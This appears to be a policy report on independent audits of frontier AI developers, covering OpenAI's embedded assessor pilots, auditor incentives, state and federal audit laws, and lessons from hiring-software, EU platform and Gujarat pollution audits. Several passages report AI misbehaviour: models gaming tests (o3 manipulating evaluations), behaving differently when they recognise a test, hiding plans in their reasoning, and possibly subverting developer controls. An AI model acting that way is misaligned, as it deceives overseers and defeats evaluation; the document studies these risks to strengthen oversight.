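| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports; limits on using what employees say |
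| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with raw reasoning, and selected tests | Nothing on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

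METR's work at OpenAI concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results but can also reward cheating that looks like success. OpenAI has selected the training run, and METR can set its own priorities within it.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce takes no payment and can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

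The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit because the public already knows least about these models. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will see them, but the public will not learn whether the committee acted on them.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a longer review, in which Apollo's team of six has four months to examine OpenAI's training, testing, internal use and whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to subvert its controls. The terms on interviews are stricter. Apollo says it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). If an engineer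 mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a log that proved it before publishing that. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing a careless remark as fact. But interviews are most useful for learning things that nobody wrote down, and Apollo may be unable to publish those without OpenAI's confirmation. It can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

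Goodfire's role is further from an audit. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI researchers, who will use its results to improve training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole, which OpenAI created voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

The arrangements also differ in how quickly findings are published. METR published its report on Anthropic one week after its staff finished their work there. OpenAI's rules include a period of "responsible disclosure", during which the company can ask an assessor to hold back a finding. A delay makes sense if the finding describes a security flaw that OpenAI has not yet fixed, but it could also postpone bad news until after a product launch.

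Anthropic's terms give its assessors more access, and METR has already used them to contradict the company on an important question. OpenAI's programme covers more subjects with more teams, but each team sees less. Access alone does not make either programme reliable. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also mattered, according to EconoTimes. Redactions make it much harder for anyone to repeat a test.

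### Tests that mislead the auditor

The calculation about 300 attacks assumed that the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Models can increasingly tell the two apart, and joint research by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behaviour. If a model refuses dangerous requests because it recognises the test, three million refusals are no better evidence of how it behaves elsewhere than 300. Auditors can make tests more realistic, but records of real work, which only the developer has, are better evidence. This is why Apollo's plan to look for subversion when OpenAI uses its models internally is valuable.

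Auditors can also read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test or plans to deceive. METR and Transluce have both obtained access to raw reasoning for this kind of work. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has warned that these models are becoming harder to monitor. Even with full access to the written reasoning, an auditor may learn little about how a model reached an answer if it solves hard problems without writing out its steps, and may miss a plan if the model can control what its reasoning shows.

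A rushed test of a dangerous ability tends to make a model look safer than it is. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported in 2025 that METR had less time to test OpenAI's o3 than an earlier model. METR expected that o3 could have scored higher if its testers had put more effort into drawing out what it could do. METR also noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour, which takes time to detect and correct.

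Even a sound finding applies only to the system the auditor tested, and a developer can change that system within days by fine-tuning the model, giving it access to the web or loosening a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one changes. They propose occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, new checks after a release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of the product in between.

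Nobody yet does all of this for a frontier developer. On 5 November, METR published its review of the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. By then, a reader deciding whether to trust Anthropic's newest model could use the review mostly as evidence of how the company assesses risk. An assessor with continuing access could also test the newer model and withdraw any finding that no longer held, but Transluce's first pilot at OpenAI ends after six weeks.

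## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the assessors now working inside them, negotiated the terms, and can decline further assessments. METR and Transluce take no payment for this work, which removes the most obvious reason to be lenient. But they still need access, and a developer that dislikes one report can choose a different assessor for the next. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) describes evaluators as professionals who audit AI systems "on behalf of the companies that create them", and lists conflicts of interest among the problems California now has to deal with.

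### The price of a harsh report

Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $2 million a year from one developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, harshness costs the firm, on average, 40% of $10 million, or $4 million. Leniency can be expensive too, if someone later shows that the firm overlooked a serious fault. A firm that cares only about money will therefore go easy on the developer when

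d × V > q × L

where V is the future profit from the client, d is the increase in the chance of losing that client after a harsh report, q is the chance that someone exposes a lenient one, and L is what exposure would cost the firm.

With a 5% chance of exposure, L has to exceed $80 million before honesty pays. A big accounting firm can lose far more than that. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which signed off on Enron's books and collapsed as a result. But a firm worth $20 million cannot lose $80 million, and a specialist in frontier AI might have only five or six possible clients, so each would be hard to replace.

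Most auditors care about more than money, and some current assessors are nonprofits with a mission, but the inequality is still useful for seeing what a given rule changes. Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer lowers d. Publishing reports and repeating some audits raises q, and lawsuits and the threat of losing a licence raise L.

### Four ways to appoint an auditor

| Design | Who selects | Who pays | Who sets the criteria | Who sees the result |
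|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the developer | Developer | Developer | The law, the developer's own framework or the contract | Developer; others if the law or contract requires it |
| Auditor drawn from a licensed pool | Developer, from a list the government controls | Developer | Government sets minimums; auditors may propose their own methods | Developer and regulator |
| Auditor assigned by a regulator | Regulator | Developer, usually through a fee, or the state | Regulator | Regulator and developer |
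| Testing by government staff | Government | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | Government | Government; the public if it publishes |

A developer that hires its own auditor can choose a firm with the right specialists and start quickly, without waiting for an agency to be set up. But the auditor then has a strong incentive to please the developer. Banning higher fees for favourable results barely helps, because the developer can pay a flat fee this year and hire a different auditor next year if it dislikes the findings.

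Licensing keeps out incompetent firms and lets the regulator sanction auditors by revoking their licences. But developers still choose their own auditors, so a licensed auditor known for being strict can end up without clients.

Having a regulator assign the auditor deals with d directly, and environmental regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat have tried a version of this with pollution auditors. Assignment leaves other ties in place, though. An evaluator may hope for a job at the developer, which is likely to pay better than evaluation. The regulator also has to know enough about the work to send a biosecurity specialist to one company and an expert on model internals to another.

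Government staff have no client to lose, and they may be able to use classified knowledge about weapons that a private firm lacks. One weakness is that there are few of them. The EU's evaluation unit, for example, has 36 people. The EU's AI Act eases this shortage by letting the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. A government may also have reasons to be lenient, such as wanting its own companies to beat foreign rivals.

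### What enacted laws require

Of the three states with frontier AI statutes, only Illinois requires an outside audit. DLA Piper (2026) calls the audit provisions the "prominent exception" in laws that are otherwise very similar. The Illinois bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to the voting record on LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

Under the Illinois act, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and assesses its internal controls for ensuring compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. It must also have no financial interest in the developer, according to a compliance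 summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

The act also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Existing standards come mostly from financial auditing and cover how to plan the work, gather evidence and document it. They don't help auditors decide how many failed attacks on a safeguard are enough to conclude that the safeguard works.

A more serious limit is that the Illinois auditor checks compliance, and the developer itself writes much of the framework it must comply with. The audit makes it harder for a developer to break a promise unnoticed, but one that promised only to consider safeguards could pass by producing minutes of a meeting where it discussed them.

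Illinois does better on public disclosure. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send the audit to the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General, according to Carahsoft. Other experts can then question an audit that looks too generous, which raises q. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation of the act and up to $3 million for each later one.

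California and New York both considered requiring audits but dropped the idea. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required an audit every year, and lawmakers removed the planned audits from SB 53. The original bill for New York's RAISE Act also required yearly independent audits, but lawmakers removed them before passing it in June 2025.

California has since started preparing for audits without requiring any. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards for independent verification organisations (IVOs), the private bodies that would carry out the assessments. AB 1405 creates a public registry and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Californian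 nonprofits such as METR may have to register, depending on how the state interprets "AI audit". Transparency Coalition reports that Virginia has ordered a study of how to license IVOs, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

Companies that have signed the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must have qualified independent evaluators test each model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full process. It can also skip it if it fails to find qualified evaluators despite starting the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, it must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

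The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer can influence whether it applies, because few teams will answer a call that offers three weeks of access and strict limits on publication. The developer also selects the evaluators, so d is as high as in Illinois. Companies that have not signed the Code can rely on their own testing, because the AI Act's preamble allows either internal or external testing.

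### The federal plan for licensed auditors

The most detailed American plan for a licensed pool is section 112 of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft that a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives released in June 2026. The section would put the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in charge of licensing IVOs. Nobody had formally introduced the bill by December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

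An applicant for a licence would submit a plan to the Center's Director. The plan would have to set out the benchmarks and methods the applicant would use, how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer made them, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Director could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Auditors would therefore decide much of the detail of the audit, within minimum requirements set by the Director.

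Each large frontier developer would have to retain a licensed IVO within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The developer would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to systems and staff. The developer could impose narrowly tailored security rules, but the IVO would have to describe any material limitation in its report.

The IVO would judge more than compliance. It would also assess whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Obernolte and Trahan define this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking the probability and size of both into account. In symbols, a model passes if

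expected benefit > probability of catastrophe × harm from catastrophe

This is an attempt to supply the minimum standard that the state laws lack, but the standard is strange. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe would pass, because the expected harm is $10 billion. If the developer could cut the chance of catastrophe to 0.1% by spending $10 million, the definition would not require it to. The benefits and the harm may also fall on different people.

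Nobody can measure the risks or the benefits well. CDT notes that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse AI systems in different settings. An IVO that accepted a developer's hopes of curing several diseases could approve almost any risk. The IVO must also compare risks with benefits separately for each category of catastrophic risk, such as help with weapons or escape from control. Read literally, this requirement might let a model pass if each risk alone is smaller than the benefits, even when the risks together are larger.

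After each audit, the IVO would report to the Director, and its lead partner would certify that the report is accurate and that the firm has no conflicts of interest. Within 30 days, the developer would have to send the Director its own account of the findings, its plan to address them, and the IVO's signed opinion on whether the plan is adequate. If the IVO later learned of something that invalidated a finding, such as a new capability, it would have seven days to report it. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that audit findings should lapse as conditions change. An IVO that believed a violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk would also have to refer the matter to the US Attorney General within seven days.

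A developer that fails to hire an IVO, denies it access or misrepresents its findings would face penalties of up to $1 million a day. But ignoring the IVO's advice is not on the list of punishable violations. The Director could write rules on when corrections become mandatory, but those rules don't exist yet.

The Director must revoke a licence if, among other reasons, the IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously weakens its work, loses its independence, uses obsolete methods, or has verified models that fail to achieve acceptable mitigation. Evidence for the last ground may arrive very late, because a model can carry an unacceptable risk for years before it causes harm, and this delay may weaken the IVO's incentive to be careful. Financial auditors get more frequent feedback because companies regularly go bankrupt.

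Other parts of the draft reduce q and L. Audit reports would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and the public would get only periodic summaries of findings across companies. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the full reports. IVOs would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had audited, unless the IVO's wilful misconduct killed or seriously injured someone. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack, for example, could not sue the auditor. The victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that followed the rules and the Director's guidance could not be guilty of it.

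Some protection from liability is reasonable, because a firm that might owe billions of dollars for missing one flaw would struggle to find insurance, and competent firms might stay out of the market. But immunity goes much further than necessary. A cap on damages, or liability only for gross negligence, would also have kept the risk manageable, and would have given auditors more reason to avoid careless reports.

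The timetable is tight too. The Commerce Secretary would have 60 days to establish the Center and another three months to appoint its Director. That leaves about seven months to write the rules, judge applications and issue licences before the first audits are due. Section 112 would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renews it, so there would be only four or five rounds of audits.

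### The California ASSURE Act

On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced AB 1, a bill that would take the choice of auditor away from the developer. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, describes the bill as a strengthened version of SB 53, with "state-assigned embedded evaluators" inside large frontier developers. METR already does similar work inside Anthropic, at Anthropic's invitation.

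The bill replaces SB 53's revenue test for large developers with a spending test, set at more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. A well-funded start-up with few customers would therefore have to admit the state's evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, adds that the bill lowers the computation threshold to 10^25 operations, the EU's figure.

Developers would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and report serious incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk. The bill covers loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026, which SB 53 may not have covered.

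The Office of Emergency Services would be able to issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, Newsweek reports. An evaluator who found a dangerous fault would be reporting to an office with the power to stop the model, whereas Apollo's team at OpenAI mainly has to persuade OpenAI to act.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is a sponsor of AB 1. Mowshowitz, who strongly favours the bill but expects technical corrections, writes that it carries out recommendations from a report by the Newsom administration. Johnson reported in October that Newsom had asked a group of experts to advise on whether to require embedded evaluators. A companion bill, SB 27, would require monthly reports on how developers divide their computing power between research, safety work and serving customers. These reports would be subject to independent verification.

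The bill is at the start of the legislative process and may change substantially. It could also conflict with the federal draft, which would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

Evaluators embedded in a company can lose their independence even when the state assigns them. An evaluator who works with the safety team every day for two years may come to share its assumptions or hesitate to embarrass people they like. Bank supervisors rotate the examiners they station inside large banks partly for this reason. California could do the same, but new evaluators would repeatedly have to learn how each company works.

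### Scarce auditors, soft auditors and leaks

CDT thinks outside assessment could involve fewer conflicts of interest and draw on a wider range of expertise than a company's own review. But it also warns that the rules need careful design, and critics have grounds to doubt that a mandate would work well soon.

There may not be enough competent auditors. METR's recent study of research speed at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks to answer one question. If six developers each needed a study of that size twice a year, the work would occupy about seven people full time. A full audit under the federal draft would cover several kinds of catastrophic risk as well as governance and compliance. If that took five times as much work, the country would need about 36 specialists. That number may be attainable, but most people with the right skills work for the developers or used to, which makes their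 independence harder to show.

Illinois has eased the problem by delaying its audits until 2028, and a legal duty creates steady demand, which should attract new firms. Ordinary auditors could do the parts of the work that don't need rare expertise, such as checking whether a company followed its own release procedure. Johnson reported that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators. Common standards would make newcomers easier to train and to judge.

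A shortage of IVOs also weakens the regulator. If only two held licences, the Director could hardly revoke one without leaving several developers unable to meet their legal duty, so both IVOs would have less reason to fear revocation. The Center might also come to rely on its licensees to explain what good practice is, which would let the industry influence the regulator through the firms it pays. Obernolte and Trahan would authorise $100 million a year for the Center and let the Director consult expert panels, read the unredacted reports and order extra audits to reproduce a finding. Those powers would be useful only if the Center employs people who can judge the quality of an audit.

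Developers might also choose the most lenient auditor. The federal draft makes this easier than it needs to be, because each IVO proposes its own methods and each developer picks its own IVO. There are good reasons to let methods differ, since nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier developer and a single official method would probably be out of date within a year. But a government that keeps a list of licensed auditors could allow different methods and still assign auditors to developers at random. Auditors would still have a reason to improve if the regulator compared their results and dropped the worst.

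The last worry is that regular audits by several firms would give thieves more targets. The security rules that the federal draft allows would limit this danger, but a developer could abuse them to hide a bad test result by calling the log a security risk and refusing to share it. The IVO would have to record the refusal in its report, which would allow the Director, but not the public, to see it and demand an explanation.

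## What mandated audits have achieved

No study has yet shown that auditing frontier developers reduces harm. Outside assessors began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI only in autumn 2026, and Illinois's yearly audits do not start until 2028. The available evidence comes from audits of hiring software in New York City, large online platforms in the EU, factories in western India, and commercial face-analysis products. These are much easier to measure than the risk of a catastrophe, but the audits' designers faced similar choices about who picks the auditor, who sees the result and what happens when it is bad.

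### New York City's hiring law

According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. Under *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021), an employer may use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them.

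The audit consists mainly of one calculation. The selection rate of a group is the share of its applicants whom the tool selects, and

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the software passes 200 of the men and 150 of the women on to an interview. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the impact ratio for women is 15/20, or 0.75. American regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 does not forbid using a tool, however low the ratio. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the law requires no specific action in response to a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

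The auditor calculates ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure can miss differences among the highest scorers. If an employer interviews only the top 5% of scorers, men may get nearly all the interviews even when men and women are equally likely to score above the median.

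Small groups cause a different problem. The city's rules include a worked example with 2,571 applicants, in which only one ratio falls below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of the 17 Native American and Alaska Native women, giving them a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90, so the figure is weak evidence about the tool. However, the rules also let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these women make up 0.7%. An auditor could therefore lawfully publish the same audit with no ratio below 0.8.

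To count as independent under the law, an auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. But auditors need no licence or approval from the city, and the company being audited can choose and pay them.

### Why silence does not prove a breach

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the documents the law requires. The students acted like job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

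The study can't establish that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. Some employers may not have used such software at all. Others may have sent their notices by email, or made their reports so hard to find that the students missed them. Most importantly, employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

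An employer therefore needs an audit if it gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview and a written test 30% each. It doesn't need one if it gives all three equal weight and never lets the software overrule the others, even if it uses the same software on the same applicants. Because outsiders cannot see these weights, researchers can count the employers that visibly comply but cannot tell which of the rest are breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

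Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. That employer changed its conduct, but nobody knows whether the people who replaced the software were fairer.

Among the employers that did publish, only nine of the 386 impact ratios in their reports were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have withheld them. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to do this, because the law's fines cannot exceed about $550,000 a year by the researchers' estimate, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence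 in a far more expensive discrimination case.

Developers can less easily exempt themselves from frontier AI laws, because they cannot escape a computation threshold by changing how much weight they give a model's output. But they have just as strong an incentive to hide a bad result.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined every audit report they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours collecting the reports and found 44, covering 116 audits, each concerning a particular tool and job. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

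In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. That is compatible with the Cornell study, where nine of 386 ratios were low, because an audit can contain a dozen or more ratios and is counted if any of them is low. The 53% figure also suggests that employers did not suppress all of their bad results.

Whether the ratios are accurate is another matter. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several cases these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Let n be the number of known applicants from a group, s the number of them whom the tool selected, and x the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie somewhere in the range

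s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose a tool selected half of the men and 40 of 100 women, giving women a reported ratio of 0.8. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women, the true selection rate for women could be anywhere between 40/150 and 90/150. With the men's rate held at 50%, the ratio could be anything from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

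About 16% of the audit reports relied on "test data", which the city allows when too few real records exist. The city sets no requirements for how auditors obtain this data. Two auditors used test data that could not have revealed a biased tool. One generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and the other used data in which every group had the same selection rate.

Readers also struggled to tell what an audit covered. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits, or the date the employer first used the tool in 86%, although the law requires employers to publish that date. They found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers overwrote the old report by posting the new one at the same web address, as some AI developers have done with their safety frameworks. Despite these gaps, one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured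 its screening features were "not influenced by any biases".

### How pooled data can hide discrimination

The city lets an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different jobs. Suppose one employer's version of a tool selects 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, while another employer's version does the reverse. In the pooled records, both groups have a selection rate of 50% and a ratio of 1, even though the ratio for Black applicants at the first employer is 0.67.

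*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics compared their play with that of the employer's existing staff. Across all the applications, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which would look fine in a New York audit.

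The researchers then calculated the ratio separately for each position, as American employment guidelines require. In 10.6% of positions, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to explain by chance. More than a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to these positions. pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model it built, and its own staff, using only pooled figures, had found no cause for concern in earlier research.

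The study shows that an auditor could follow the prescribed method correctly, with complete and honest data, and still miss the discrimination. It doesn't show that anyone broke New York City's law, because most of these applications had nothing to do with New York. A frontier audit could also miss a serious problem if it reported one average refusal rate across all dangerous requests. A model that refuses 99% of them overall might still answer most questions about one particular pathogen.

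### The city's enforcement

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, though it normally handles matters such as misleading prices and unpaid wages. Its commissioner at the time told the City Council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the job (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also reported few complaints, but this is weak evidence that employers comply, since job applicants rarely know that software has rejected them.

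The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test complaints by phone to the city's helpline. 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer accused in the complaint.

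Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department had taken its 32 companies from the lists compiled by the Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. It had therefore checked only employers that had already published something. An employer that ignored the law completely would have been safer from this review than one that published a flawed audit. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, one of the main sellers of these audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement.)

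The 17 problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. They are "potential" problems because nobody has fully investigated them. The department denied that there was evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed its limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. But it declined the changes most likely to reach employers that have published nothing: studying why so few people complain, setting up a process for finding violators without a complaint, and investigating all of the Comptroller's findings.

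Enforcement may become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes a bigger budget, a new division for research and analytics, and a new commissioner with a reputation for aggressive cases. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

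Legislators elsewhere seem less keen on mandating bias audits than they were. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires notices to applicants and employees instead of bias audits, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). But it lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, so a careful employer can benefit from testing its software, whereas in New York an honest audit mostly creates legal risk.

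After more than three years, nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has made hiring in New York fairer. It has produced a small market for auditors and some public data, and it may have led a few employers to drop their tools.

### The EU's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer parallel to frontier AI, because its auditors examine large technology companies that know far more about their systems than any regulator does. The Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that the auditor must reach a "reasonable level of assurance" about whether the company complies with the Act's obligations. The phrase comes from financial auditing and means high but not absolute confidence.

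The obligations range from the simple, such as publishing a contact point, to the very vague, such as reducing a platform's "systemic risks" to elections or to children. For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The company then has a month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

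The first reports came out in late 2024. The auditors found that the platforms complied with most of their obligations but gave negative conclusions on some. Big accounting firms did most of the work. EY alone audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Snapchat, Pinterest, Apple's App Store and several Google services, judging by the reports that *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) and *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) cite.

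Researchers have mainly criticised the audits' methods. *Beyond the Checkbox* compares four of the first reports, including EY's on Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's on TikTok, and finds that the auditors used inconsistent methods and examined the platforms' algorithms in little technical depth. One provision it considers requires platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. An auditor can read the company's policy and check that the settings page includes this option. A better test would create two accounts with very different habits, select the option on both and see whether their feeds still differed. The paper recommends simulated users of this kind. *Doing Audits Right?* similarly recommends sampling actual content and having lawyers analyse it, since a description of a moderation system doesn't show how much illegal material gets through.

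It is harder to tell whether regulators have made much use of the audits. The European Commission imposed its first fine under the Act in December 2025, charging X (formerly Twitter) €120 million. But it had opened that case in December 2023, nearly a year before the first audit reports appeared, so the audits cannot have prompted the case. The reports may still help officials decide what to investigate next, and companies may fix problems before an audit. Both effects are hard to observe from outside, and no study has measured whether the audits made any platform safer.

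The platform audits suggest that a large accounting firm auditing a frontier AI developer may check only whether the company followed its own procedures, unless the law or the regulator requires technical tests.

### Random assignment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that audits can change conduct comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has many textile and chemical plants. The state already required certain plants to have a private auditor measure their air and water pollution every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as with audits of hiring software in New York. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

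The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, were placed under a new arrangement, and the rest stayed under the old one. In the new arrangement, the regulator assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could neither pick a lenient auditor nor withhold payment from a strict one. A separate technical team repeated the auditors' measurements at some plants, also chosen at random. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these back-checks.

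Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the back-checks showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. That is a modest but worthwhile improvement from changing who hires the auditor. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator could order a plant to close.

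Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. Using the same instruments, they reported more truthfully under the new rules, which changed who hired them and whether anyone would check their work. The old system's failure is therefore unlikely to have come from a lack of skill or from a few dishonest firms.

The experiment has two important limits. It tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment, central payment and the back-checks each contributed to the improvement. A government that adopted only the cheapest part might see a much smaller one. The auditors were also measuring something simple. Dust concentration in a chimney has a unit and a legal limit, and a second team can measure it again a week later, but nobody has an equivalent instrument for the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon.

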